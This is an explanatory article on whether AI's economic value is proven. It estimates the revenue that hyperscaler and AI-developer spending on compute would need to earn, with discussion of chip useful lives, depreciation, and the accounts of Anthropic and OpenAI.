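# Is the economic value of AI still unproven? What the answer means for compute demand and the valuations of AI firms

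## What does it mean to say that AI's economic value is unproven?

For investors in 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means large models that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks for paying customers. These models need a lot of computing capacity, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Goldman Sachs projected in August that worldwide capital expenditure on AI (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) would exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* Companies spend this money well before they collect most of the revenue they hope will repay it.

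Economists and investors disagree about whether the money spent on AI chips will pay off. They often describe this as a dispute about AI's economic value. In the widest sense, that value is what AI is worth to everyone who gains from it, whether or not anyone pays for it or statistics record it. Few of them think the value is zero. They disagree about its size and timing, and above all about who ends up with it, because the people who gain from AI are often not the people who paid for the chips.

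### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose a business pays one dollar to Anthropic, an AI developer (a company that builds and sells access to its own leading models), for the use of its model Claude. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned sale of shares, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, drew out the main figures. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. It spent $2.4 billion on inference, which is running its models to answer customers, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and for developing future models. That works out at about 15 cents of the dollar for serving the customer and 60 cents for building whatever the customer will use next. (Anthropic also puts its revenue at more than two dollars for every dollar of computing infrastructure. That is hard to square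 with those two sums, and presumably rests on a narrower count.)

Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so a large part of those 75 cents goes to cloud companies. The biggest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, are called hyperscalers. Newer and often heavily indebted companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds.

*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that a typical AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs the cloud company $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, make up 60% of the total cost of owning the data centre. Much of the server money goes to the chip's designer, usually Nvidia, which then pays its own suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the parts for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025, up from about $22 billion a year earlier.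 By the end of 2025, fast memory made up 63% of that spending. The rest went on processor dies, the packaging that joins them to the memory, and other items.

Profitability varies along this chain. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had sorted AI companies into models and applications, cloud, energy, and chips, and found that sellers of models and applications were the least profitable. In most industries, by contrast, the company nearest the final customer earns higher margins.

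The order of payment matters more than the shares because it determines who loses if the customer stops paying. The cloud company buys the chips first, and the customer pays last. Anthropic has promised its cloud partners at least $475 billion in future purchases, Kahn reports, and much of that is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes it whether or not anyone uses the capacity. Most of its customers have made no such commitment. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The developer and its shareholders would therefore bear the first loss. Anthropic holds $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which would cover a little over a quarter of the $475 billion, though the bills fall due over years.

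If the developer cannot pay, the cloud company is left with a building full of ageing chips. It can rent them to somebody else, but probably for less, since a slump that ruins one developer is likely to have hurt the others. Any lenders to the cloud company are next to face losses. The chip maker already has its money for the chips it delivered, but it loses future orders, and so do its suppliers, who may have built factories to fill them.

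An exception is circular financing, in which some chip makers invest in or lend to customers who then commit to buy their chips. If such a customer fails, the chip maker loses money both as a supplier and as an investor or lender. Finance professors on the Chicago Booth Review panel disagreed about how much this matters. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought such funding makes the industry more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT saw an advantage in it, because losses that stay with chip suppliers do not reach banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke, who was undecided, pointed out that the sums are small next to Nvidia's cash flows. Duffie and Parker can both be right, because circular financing can make trouble in the industry more likely while keeping it from spreading to the rest of the economy.

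### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about AI's value tend to mix up four claims: that AI is useful, that it raises measured productivity, that the companies selling it earn a return on their investment, and that their shares are worth their current price. The example of an imaginary bookkeeper shows how these claims differ.

Suppose a professional pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that saves her several hours, which she spends writing more careful letters to the same clients for the same fees. She would pay up to $100 for the assistant, and the $80 difference is her consumer surplus. Productivity statistics don't capture this benefit because they measure output per hour of work, and her fees and hours haven't changed.

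Now suppose she uses the time to take on new clients and bills $500 more each month for the same hours. Measured productivity goes up. But a rival developer releases an equally good assistant for $2 a month, and her supplier has to match that price even though each subscriber costs it $15 a month, including chips. She is $498 a month better off, while her supplier loses $13 a month on her subscription.

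Without the rival, the seller again charges $20 and makes a profit of $5 a month on each of its million subscribers, or $60 million a year. If it invested $400 million to get there, it earns a good return of 15% a year. But investors have bid up its shares until the whole company costs $3 billion. Anyone who buys at that price earns 2% a year, and the business must grow several times over for the purchase to make sense.

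The same gaps appear in discussions of real companies. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, warn that "adoption is not productivity, and productivity is not necessarily captured by public shareholders". Nor do the claims have to come true in order. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, found the boom in the profit margins of companies that sell AI and its equipment, and no sign of it in the margins of the large American companies outside technology that buy it. Some sellers, in other words, are earning well before most buyers can point to a gain. (Margins are an imperfect test of the buyers' gain. Firms that compete hard may hand their savings to their own customers.)

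Whether AI's economic value is "unproven" therefore depends on which claim about its value is meant. The number of people using AI doesn't show whether the data centres will pay for themselves, and AI can be useful to someone every day even if national productivity is flat.

### The profitable, competitive and shortfall cases

Three outcomes cover most of what the two sides are arguing about.

| Case | What happens | Do the sellers recover their investment? |
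|---|---|---|
| Profitable | AI creates large value soon, and the companies selling it keep enough of it | Yes |
| Competitive | AI creates large value, but competition passes most of it to users | No, or only a few do |
| Shortfall | AI's value turns out too small, or arrives too late | No |

In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker draws the same distinctions from the shareholder's point of view. He says buyers of AI shares are making three bets at once, that productivity growth will soar, that AI companies will keep the gains as profit, and that American companies in particular will keep them. If the productivity bet fails, the result is the shortfall case. If productivity soars but either of the other bets fails, the world may be much richer and shareholders still disappointed. Baker cites the internet as a precedent, because providers such as Verizon and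 Comcast are large and profitable but captured only a tiny fraction of what society gained from it. He adds that Chinese developers sell models almost as good as the American ones for a fifth or even a tenth of the price.

The competitive case is easy to overlook because data centres can be full even when returns are poor. AI developers charge by the token, a small chunk of text. Slok (2026), in *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*, argues that if token prices fall towards zero for most uses, there will not be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even while demand for compute surges.

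These outcomes are for the industry as a whole, and individual companies can fare differently. Wang and Chen insist on judging each layer of the industry separately, since a chip maker with scarce products and high margins is in a different position from a start-up that resells another company's model. Companies that buy AI are in a different position again, and for the bookkeeper the competitive case is the best of the three.

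### How doubt gets into a price

A share is a claim on future cash, and the standard way to value it is discounted cash flow: add up the cash the company will produce, counting later cash for less. Wang and Chen give the usual formula, which for a forecast of n years comes to

V = FCF₁/(1 + r) + FCF₂/(1 + r)² + … + (FCFₙ + TV)/(1 + r)ⁿ

FCF is free cash flow, or cash from operations minus capex, and r is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. TV, the terminal value, is the value of all free cash flow after the last year of the forecast. If r is 10%, $100 due in one year is worth $91 today, and $100 due in five years is worth $62. At the same rate, the imaginary AI seller earning a steady $60 million a year forever would be worth $600 million, a fifth of what its shareholders paid.

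At that discount rate, a company loses 38% of its value if every payment arrives five years late, even if the payments are no smaller. Slok worries about this kind of delay, a payoff that takes "five years rather than five months". The companies now building data centres are especially exposed because their forecasts for the next few years are mostly spending. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after capex of $51.4 billion, and that its shares fell by as much as 13%. When current cash flow is negative, nearly all of a company's value comes from later years and the terminal value, which are most sensitive to small changes in assumptions.

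Nobody knows which case will come about, so investors have to average over them. With two outcomes the arithmetic is

V = p × V(high) + (1 − p) × V(low)

where p is the probability of the good outcome. Say a developer's share is worth 150 in the profitable case and 40 otherwise. If investors put p at 0.6, the share is worth 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 40 = 106. If they become a little less sure and put p at 0.5, it is worth 95. The price has dropped by a tenth, and nothing has yet happened to profits. No customer has left either.

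A change in a share price is evidence that investors have changed their minds, which is weaker than evidence that AI has succeeded or failed. An observer also cannot work out the probability of the good outcome from the price alone. An investor who believes that outcome is worth 200, rather than 150, would also pay 106 while giving it a chance of only about 41%. Anyone who calls today's prices justified is therefore making a claim about both the odds and the payoffs. The share will turn out to be worth either 150 or 40, never 106, so a price that was fair given the odds can look foolish afterwards.

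### Who believes what

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks AI has already shown its economic value. He calls Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. These figures are good evidence that customers will pay a developer more than its current running costs. But they cover only one company, and they don't show whether commitments that he puts at roughly $800 billion will pay off. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth is also optimistic, though his case rests on future benefits. He told the Booth panel that AI probably puts the wider economy at risk, but that the expected benefits are high enough to make the gamble extremely favourable.

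Others expect the value to come later. Nicholas Bloom, an economist at Stanford, told the Chinese business news service Yicai that major technologies usually need more than ten years to move a whole economy, and that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect in their first five (高, 2026, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*). Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that personal computers slightly depressed productivity for four years, raised it significantly only after eight, and had their largest effect in year twelve (Fortune, July 2026). If AI followed the same path from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, it would raise productivity significantly in 2030 at the earliest and have its largest effect around 2034. One earlier technology is weak evidence for a forecast, and Bloom notes that many people expect generative AI to break the pattern and produce gains within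 five years.

The third camp doubts that the investment can be repaid at all. Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, names the technology writer Ed Zitron among the critics who question whether returns can ever justify the spending. Baker's complaint is mainly about share prices: he calculates that they make sense only if productivity grows by 4% to 5% a year, against 1.5% to 2% recently. Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School states a condition where the critics give a verdict. Her research treats the spending as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years, with bankruptcy as a risk for the companies if it does not, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026)

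AI's economic gains could come too late for the owners of today's chips. A chip has a useful life, the years in which it earns money before its owner must replace it. If that life were six years, a chip bought in 2026 would need replacing in 2032, two years before the peak that Peng's comparison implies. Its owner could therefore lose money on it even if Bloom is right about the economy.

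## How much revenue would the investment in computing need to earn?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan capex of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to the company guidance from October totaled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which is 84% of the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024. In the third quarter of 2025 they spent $113 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

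| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Every plan has grown since January. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

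Other totals differ mostly because they cover different companies. The consultancy Bain adds Oracle and arrives at $780 billion, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026). The analyst firm TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies and arrives at $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That total is up 106% in a year, which implies about $465 billion for the same nine companies in 2025.

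For 2027 Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from the nine companies it counts. S&P Global Ratings expects more than $1.3 trillion from six companies, the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). S&P does not expect their free cash flow to recover until 2029. Much of this money is already under contract. At the end of September Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

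### How much of the spending is for AI

Not all of this capex is for AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, and about a third went to the rest of the company. Companies don't publish exactly how much of their capex is for AI, so outsiders have to estimate it.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI investment by subtracting what the American hyperscalers spent in 2022 from their later spending, because the bank's analysts think AI absorbed nearly all the growth since then. The estimate also includes spending by private companies, smaller listed ones and companies outside the United States. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States, and about $1.8 trillion in total since 2022. Two cross-checks,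 one based on the profits of AI suppliers and the other on official investment and trade data, gave similar answers for 2026. The main weakness is the subtraction, since an Amazon warehouse could count as AI investment if it took spending above the 2022 level.

Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) give a simpler rule of thumb in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*. They cite an estimate that about 75% of the five largest spenders' capex goes to AI infrastructure. At that rate, AI accounts for $540 billion of the $720 billion.

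### The $600 billion question

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked how much revenue would justify the chips companies were buying. He started with Nvidia's annual rate of data centre sales, which was heading for $150 billion. He doubled it because chips were only about half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going on energy, buildings and back-up generators. He then doubled it again to allow for the profit margin of the businesses using the chips, which he assumed to be 50%. This gave a required revenue of $600 billion a year, and Cahn asked which customers would provide it.

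The same calculation now gives a much larger figure. NVIDIA reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $430 billion at an annual rate. Doubling that gives $861 billion, and doubling it again gives $1.72 trillion.

Cahn's first doubling gives a reasonable total because two errors nearly cancel. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study, put computing equipment at about 65% of AI capex in 2026, so Cahn should have multiplied by about 1.5 instead of 2. But they also assume that Nvidia receives only three-quarters of the money spent on compute, and Cahn left out other companies' chips. Correcting both errors gives $889 billion, close to the $861 billion from doubling.

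A more serious flaw is that Cahn charged the whole cost of the chips against one year's revenue. A company that buys a chip can earn revenue from it for as long as customers will pay to use it, so it does not need to recover the full cost in the first year.

### Spreading the cost over the years

The better method treats the investment like a mortgage. It finds the equal yearly payment that returns the money, plus a required profit, by the time the asset is worn out or obsolete:

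Required yearly revenue = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / m

K is the investment, r the required yearly return and n the useful life in years. The last term, m, is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. The middle part of the formula comes from the discounting in the previous section. A payment of $1 a year for n years is worth (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)/r dollars today, so dividing K by that amount gives the yearly payment that repays the investment.

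If K is $720 billion, the return is 10%, m is 0.6 and the useful life is five years, the owners need $190 billion a year after running costs. In the first year, $72 billion of that is the 10% return and $118 billion pays back part of the investment. To have $190 billion left over, they need revenue of $317 billion a year.

| Useful life | Needed each year after running costs | Required yearly revenue |
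|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $290 billion | about $480 billion |
| 5 years | $190 billion | $317 billion |
| 8 years | $135 billion | $225 billion |

The useful life matters more than the required return. With a five-year life, raising the return from 10% to 15% increases the revenue needed from $317 billion to $358 billion. Keeping the return at 10% but cutting the life to three years increases it to $480 billion. Running costs also matter a good deal. With a five-year life and m at 0.4, the revenue needed is $475 billion. If a data centre opens a year late, every figure in the table rises by a tenth, because its owner needs a 10% return for the extra year of waiting.

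Wang and Chen list the share of capacity in use among the factors that decide whether capex pays back. When less capacity is in use, the required revenue hardly changes, because idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, but the owner has to earn it from fewer hours of rented time.

The table's assumption that buildings last only as long as chips makes the required revenue too high. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If all four companies divided their capex that way, and the chips lasted five years and the buildings twenty, the required revenue would fall from $317 billion to $255 billion. Counting only the three-quarters of capex that is for AI would lower it to about $190 billion.

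In another respect, the table understates the revenue needed. It shows what the owner of the chips needs to earn, but the owner is often a cloud company that rents them to an AI developer with other expenses. Anthropic spent about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. A developer that spent the same share would have to collect about $420 billion from its customers to pay the chip owner $317 billion. Adding the two sums would count the same money twice, because the $420 billion includes the $317 billion.

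All these figures cover a single year's investment, and each new year's investment raises the revenue needed. Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion, which would require about $640 billion in revenue a year if chips last five years and buildings last twenty. The bank expects AI investment to rise from 0.9% of world output in 2026 to 1.3%, or roughly $1.45 trillion, in 2027. That would add about $510 billion to the revenue needed, bringing it to about $1.15 trillion a year by 2028.

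Because these investments accumulate, Cahn's estimate is roughly right for an industry that keeps buying at the same rate, though far too high for a single year's chips. With a five-year life, his $861 billion of data centre costs would require $379 billion of revenue a year. If companies spend $861 billion every year, then after five years they are repaying five years of investment at once and need $1.9 trillion a year, slightly more than the $1.72 trillion from his method.

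### How long does an AI chip last?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over a useful life that they choose, recording it as depreciation, a yearly expense that reduces reported profit. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that Amazon had cut its figure for data centre assets from six years to five because AI technology was moving faster, while Microsoft had stayed at six. Depreciating $720 billion over six years reduces reported profit by $120 billion a year, compared with $240 billion a year over three years.

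So far, reported profits reflect only a small part of the cost of the investment boom. Wallstreetcn put the yearly depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion, roughly a sixth of what they are spending this year.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks these lives are too long. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The case for a shorter life is that Nvidia releases a new design every year, and each does much more work per dollar than the last. Once new chips are cheap enough, an old one may not earn enough to cover its electricity bill, even if it still works perfectly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November that software can keep old hardware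 productive for longer.

Older AI chips have stayed in service for a long time. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists the dates when cloud companies retired theirs. Google switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model came out. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the older K80 after about seven. They retired all three models for reasons other than chip failure.

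Zeoli also rebuts the popular statistic that 9% of AI chips fail each year. It comes from a training run at Meta on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, where faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. But a restart can fix most such interruptions. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced 0.36% of one chip model and 0.82% of another per year. Those rates are far below 9%, though they are rough because they are based on only six replaced cards.

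This is good evidence against the idea that chips wear out in three years, but weaker evidence that six years is the right figure for the accounts. Zeoli counts from the launch of each model, so a cloud company that bought a P100 two years after launch had it for seven years at most. More importantly, a chip can stay switched on while earning very little. As Rajgopal puts it, "Old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right." He adds that they do not prove that the investment earns enough either.

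Zeoli thinks service life is the wrong variable to argue about, because a GPU earns most of its money early. Suppose, in the mortgage formula, that revenue from a batch of chips falls by 25% a year as better ones arrive. To repay $720 billion over five years, the owners then need revenue of $493 billion in the first year, declining to $156 billion in the fifth, instead of a steady $317 billion. Keeping the chips running for eight years lowers the first year's requirement only to $441 billion. Under these assumptions, an investor would learn more from what a three-year-old chip earns than from when it is retired.

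The best sign that old chips still earn well is the high rent customers pay for them. Lee and Greenbaum judged in April 2026 that rents for two older Nvidia models were consistent with useful lives of five to six years or more. They also warned that a shortage of capacity might be keeping those rents high. If so, the chips' long useful lives would end with the shortage, just when owners would most need the income.

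### Why estimates run from $650 billion to $6 trillion

Published estimates from banks and consultants differ by a factor of nine. In January 2026, *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) gave JPMorgan's estimate that more than $5 trillion of investment over five years would need to bring in $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. The bank has since raised its forecast of AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026).

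The $650 billion is hard to defend as the annual revenue needed to repay the investment. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for electricity, staff and replacing every chip. Even with no running costs, repaying the $5 trillion at that return would take about 15 years. If chips last five years, buildings last twenty and m is 0.6, the required revenue is about $1.8 trillion a year.

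Bain's estimate is at the other end, at $6 trillion a year. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes that capital spending should be about 25% of revenue, as it has tended to be at cloud companies. The estimate tripled in a year because the spending forecast tripled. Bain (2025) had applied the same ratio to $500 billion of capital spending and got $2 trillion.

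A ratio of 25% describes a comfortable cloud business with room for research, sales staff and healthy profits. It is not the point at which an investor breaks even. By the mortgage formula, a company that bought five-year chips at a steady rate could spend about 45% of its revenue on them and still earn 10%. (AWS is well past both figures, since its capex in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.)

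Lee and Greenbaum set out a year-by-year path for capex, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or $7.6 trillion in all, but do not estimate revenue. Applying the formula to that path gives a figure that can be compared directly with Bain's. By 2032, owners would be repaying the cost of five years of chips and six years of buildings and power equipment, and would need about $2.5 trillion a year in revenue.

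| Estimate | Spending it covers | Main assumption | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliaga (JPMorgan) | Over $5 trillion across five years | 10% return, little allowance for replacing chips | $650 billion |
| Cahn's method, updated | Nvidia's data centre sales of $430 billion a year | One year's revenue covers the whole cost | $1.7 trillion |
| Formula, on Lee and Greenbaum's path | $7.6 trillion, 2026 to 2031 | 10% return, five-year chips, 40% running costs | $2.5 trillion |
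| Bain | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | Capex is 25% of revenue | $6 trillion |

Shortening the life of the chips to three years barely changes the $2.5 trillion, because the path fixes how much companies spend. They would have fewer years' purchases to repay at any time, each at a higher yearly cost, and the two effects nearly cancel. But they would have to earn the money from about a third less equipment in service, measured by purchase price. The cost would also arrive sooner. Lee and Greenbaum put depreciation on computing equipment in 2028 at $281 billion if chips last seven years and $655 billion if they last three.

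The $2.5 trillion and $6 trillion figures differ partly because they count different companies' revenue. The owners of the chips need $2.5 trillion. If they rented all their chips to developers with Anthropic's cost structure, final customers would have to pay about $3.3 trillion. Most of the gap between that and $6 trillion is Bain's allowance for a normal cloud company's other costs and profits. If the question is only whether the investment repays its owners, between $2.5 trillion and $3.3 trillion is the more reasonable target for the early 2030s, provided companies do spend that much.

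Bain thinks the AI products that exist today could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Toward the $6 trillion target, it adds about $1.5 trillion from chatbots that carry advertisements, self-driving vehicles and other automation, and robots and industrial simulation. Products that nobody has yet invented would have to supply the remaining $2.7 trillion or so. The lower target is much easier to reach, but it still exceeds what Bain expects from existing products. The $640 billion a year needed for investment up to the end of 2026 is about half the low end of Bain's range, so existing products could cover it by 2031. But a five-year chip bought in 2026 reaches the end of its life that same year.

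## How much are customers paying for AI, and does it cover the cost?

Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. They paid another $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue covered everything the company spent on its business, including the development of its next models, in the second quarter but not in the first or third. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had almost three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and lost far more money.

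### Anthropic's accounts, line by line

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a preliminary prospectus, with the usual warning that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Auditors have checked the annual accounts up to 2025 but not the 2026 figures (Strauss and O'Reilly, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, 2026). A week after the filing, the company added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table uses the summary of that amendment in Sacra's *Anthropic*, and its first-quarter compute figure is the total minus the other two quarters.

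| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | loss of $0.6 billion |

In early 2025 Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*.

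Spending on compute was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents of each dollar of revenue. Over nine months, the share was 57 cents. Both are well below Kahn's 75 cents, probably because his figure for research includes researchers' pay and other expenses. The lower share makes repayment harder, because less of each customer's dollar reaches the owners of the chips. For chip owners to receive the $2.5 trillion a year they would need in the early 2030s, final customers would have to pay about $4.4 trillion a year at 57 cents, compared with $3.3 trillion at 75 cents.

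Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs are largely fixed before it knows what its sales will be. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not the seats are full. Compute costs grew more slowly than revenue in the second quarter (64% against 144%) but faster in the third (77% against 47%).

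Two items explain Anthropic's third-quarter loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The spending on short-term compute, which was half the quarter's compute bill, is more likely to recur, because Anthropic will keep needing such compute if it keeps growing faster than planned.

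Anthropic's cash flow looks stronger than its profit. It spent only $482 million of its first-half operating cash flow on capex (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Over nine months, operating cash flow was $6.6 billion, but perhaps a third of that came from interest rather than customers. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion of interest in that period on cash and investments funded mostly by investors, and US accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash flow.

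### An $80 billion loss beside an adjusted profit

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 in exchange for a promise of ten shares, when each share is worth $10. If the share price rises to $80, the company owes the investor shares worth $800. Accounting rules require it to record the extra $700 as a loss, although it pays out no cash. This loss grows as the company does better. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company, but this doesn't affect whether customers pay enough to cover its bills.

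Charges of this kind came to about $72 billion in the first half and another $21.9 billion in the third quarter. In 2025, an accounting charge of roughly $34 billion also made up most of a $42 billion net loss, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which was $1.62 billion in the first half, or 10% of revenue. This excludes about $2.3 billion of donations and employees' pay in shares. Excluding donations is reasonable for judging the business, but excluding pay is less so, since the company would presumably have to offer its engineers more cash if it stopped giving them shares. The unadjusted operating result is the better guide. Over nine months it was a loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, so Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar it took in.

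### Does each model repay its own training?

Serving customers is very profitable. Inference cost Anthropic only 15% of its first-half revenue, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the profit margin on it at 85% (许, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*). SemiAnalysis put the margin at 41% after all compute costs, including research and training. Staff, sales and other costs use up the rest. The 85% figure depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between customers and research, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes the share that serves customers, less than a third, as an estimate.

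Optimists argue that AI developers' overall losses are misleading because each model makes money on its own. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train this year and earns $2 billion next year after the cost of serving customers. If the developer spends $5 billion next year training a bigger successor, it reports a $3 billion loss that year, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. The developer will keep reporting losses as long as each model costs so much more than the last, and will become profitable when that growth stops.

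The first half of this argument holds up for Anthropic's recent models. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. At an 85% margin, they earned about $11.5 billion in three months after serving costs. Anthropic's whole compute bill for 2025 was $7.3 billion, and the compute it used for anything other than serving customers in the first half of 2026 cost another $6.5 billion. If these models had to cover all $13.8 billion, which is far more than their fair share, they would earn it back in about four months. Even if the expensive short-term compute had doubled the cost of serving, it would take less than five months.

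The second half of the argument is weaker, because it assumes that a developer could stop paying for bigger models and keep its customers. If most revenue comes from models less than about six months old, a developer has little time to earn money from each model before the next one replaces it. Lorica thinks that cutting research could improve margins for a while but would give competitors an opening. Training is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment, and that cost is growing quickly. If serving customers again took 15% of revenue, Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on research and training compute in the third quarter, as much as it spent on all compute in 2025.

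Anthropic's operating result already includes this spending, so the second-quarter profit is stronger evidence than any calculation for a single model. Future profits will be harder to interpret. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available, but is increasingly leasing equipment directly. Accounting rules treat those leases more like investments, so a change in reported profit may partly reflect a change in how the company obtains its chips.

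### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* includes these figures, which come from audited accounts that OpenAI did not publish. Ed Zitron, a critic of AI spending, obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified his reporting.

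In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent $2.76. Anthropic's accounts changed completely over the next nine months, so OpenAI's leaked 2025 figures are weak evidence of its position now. Comparing them with Anthropic's more recent figures doesn't show that Anthropic has a sound business and OpenAI does not.

Only outside estimates of OpenAI's 2026 sales are available. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue that month at $65 billion, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so OpenAI's revenue would be at most about $35 a year per weekly user.

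| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Published and audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Published, unaudited |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of October 2026 | $80 billion | Sacra's estimate |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited but leaked |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, July 2026 | about $35 billion | Difference between two outside estimates |

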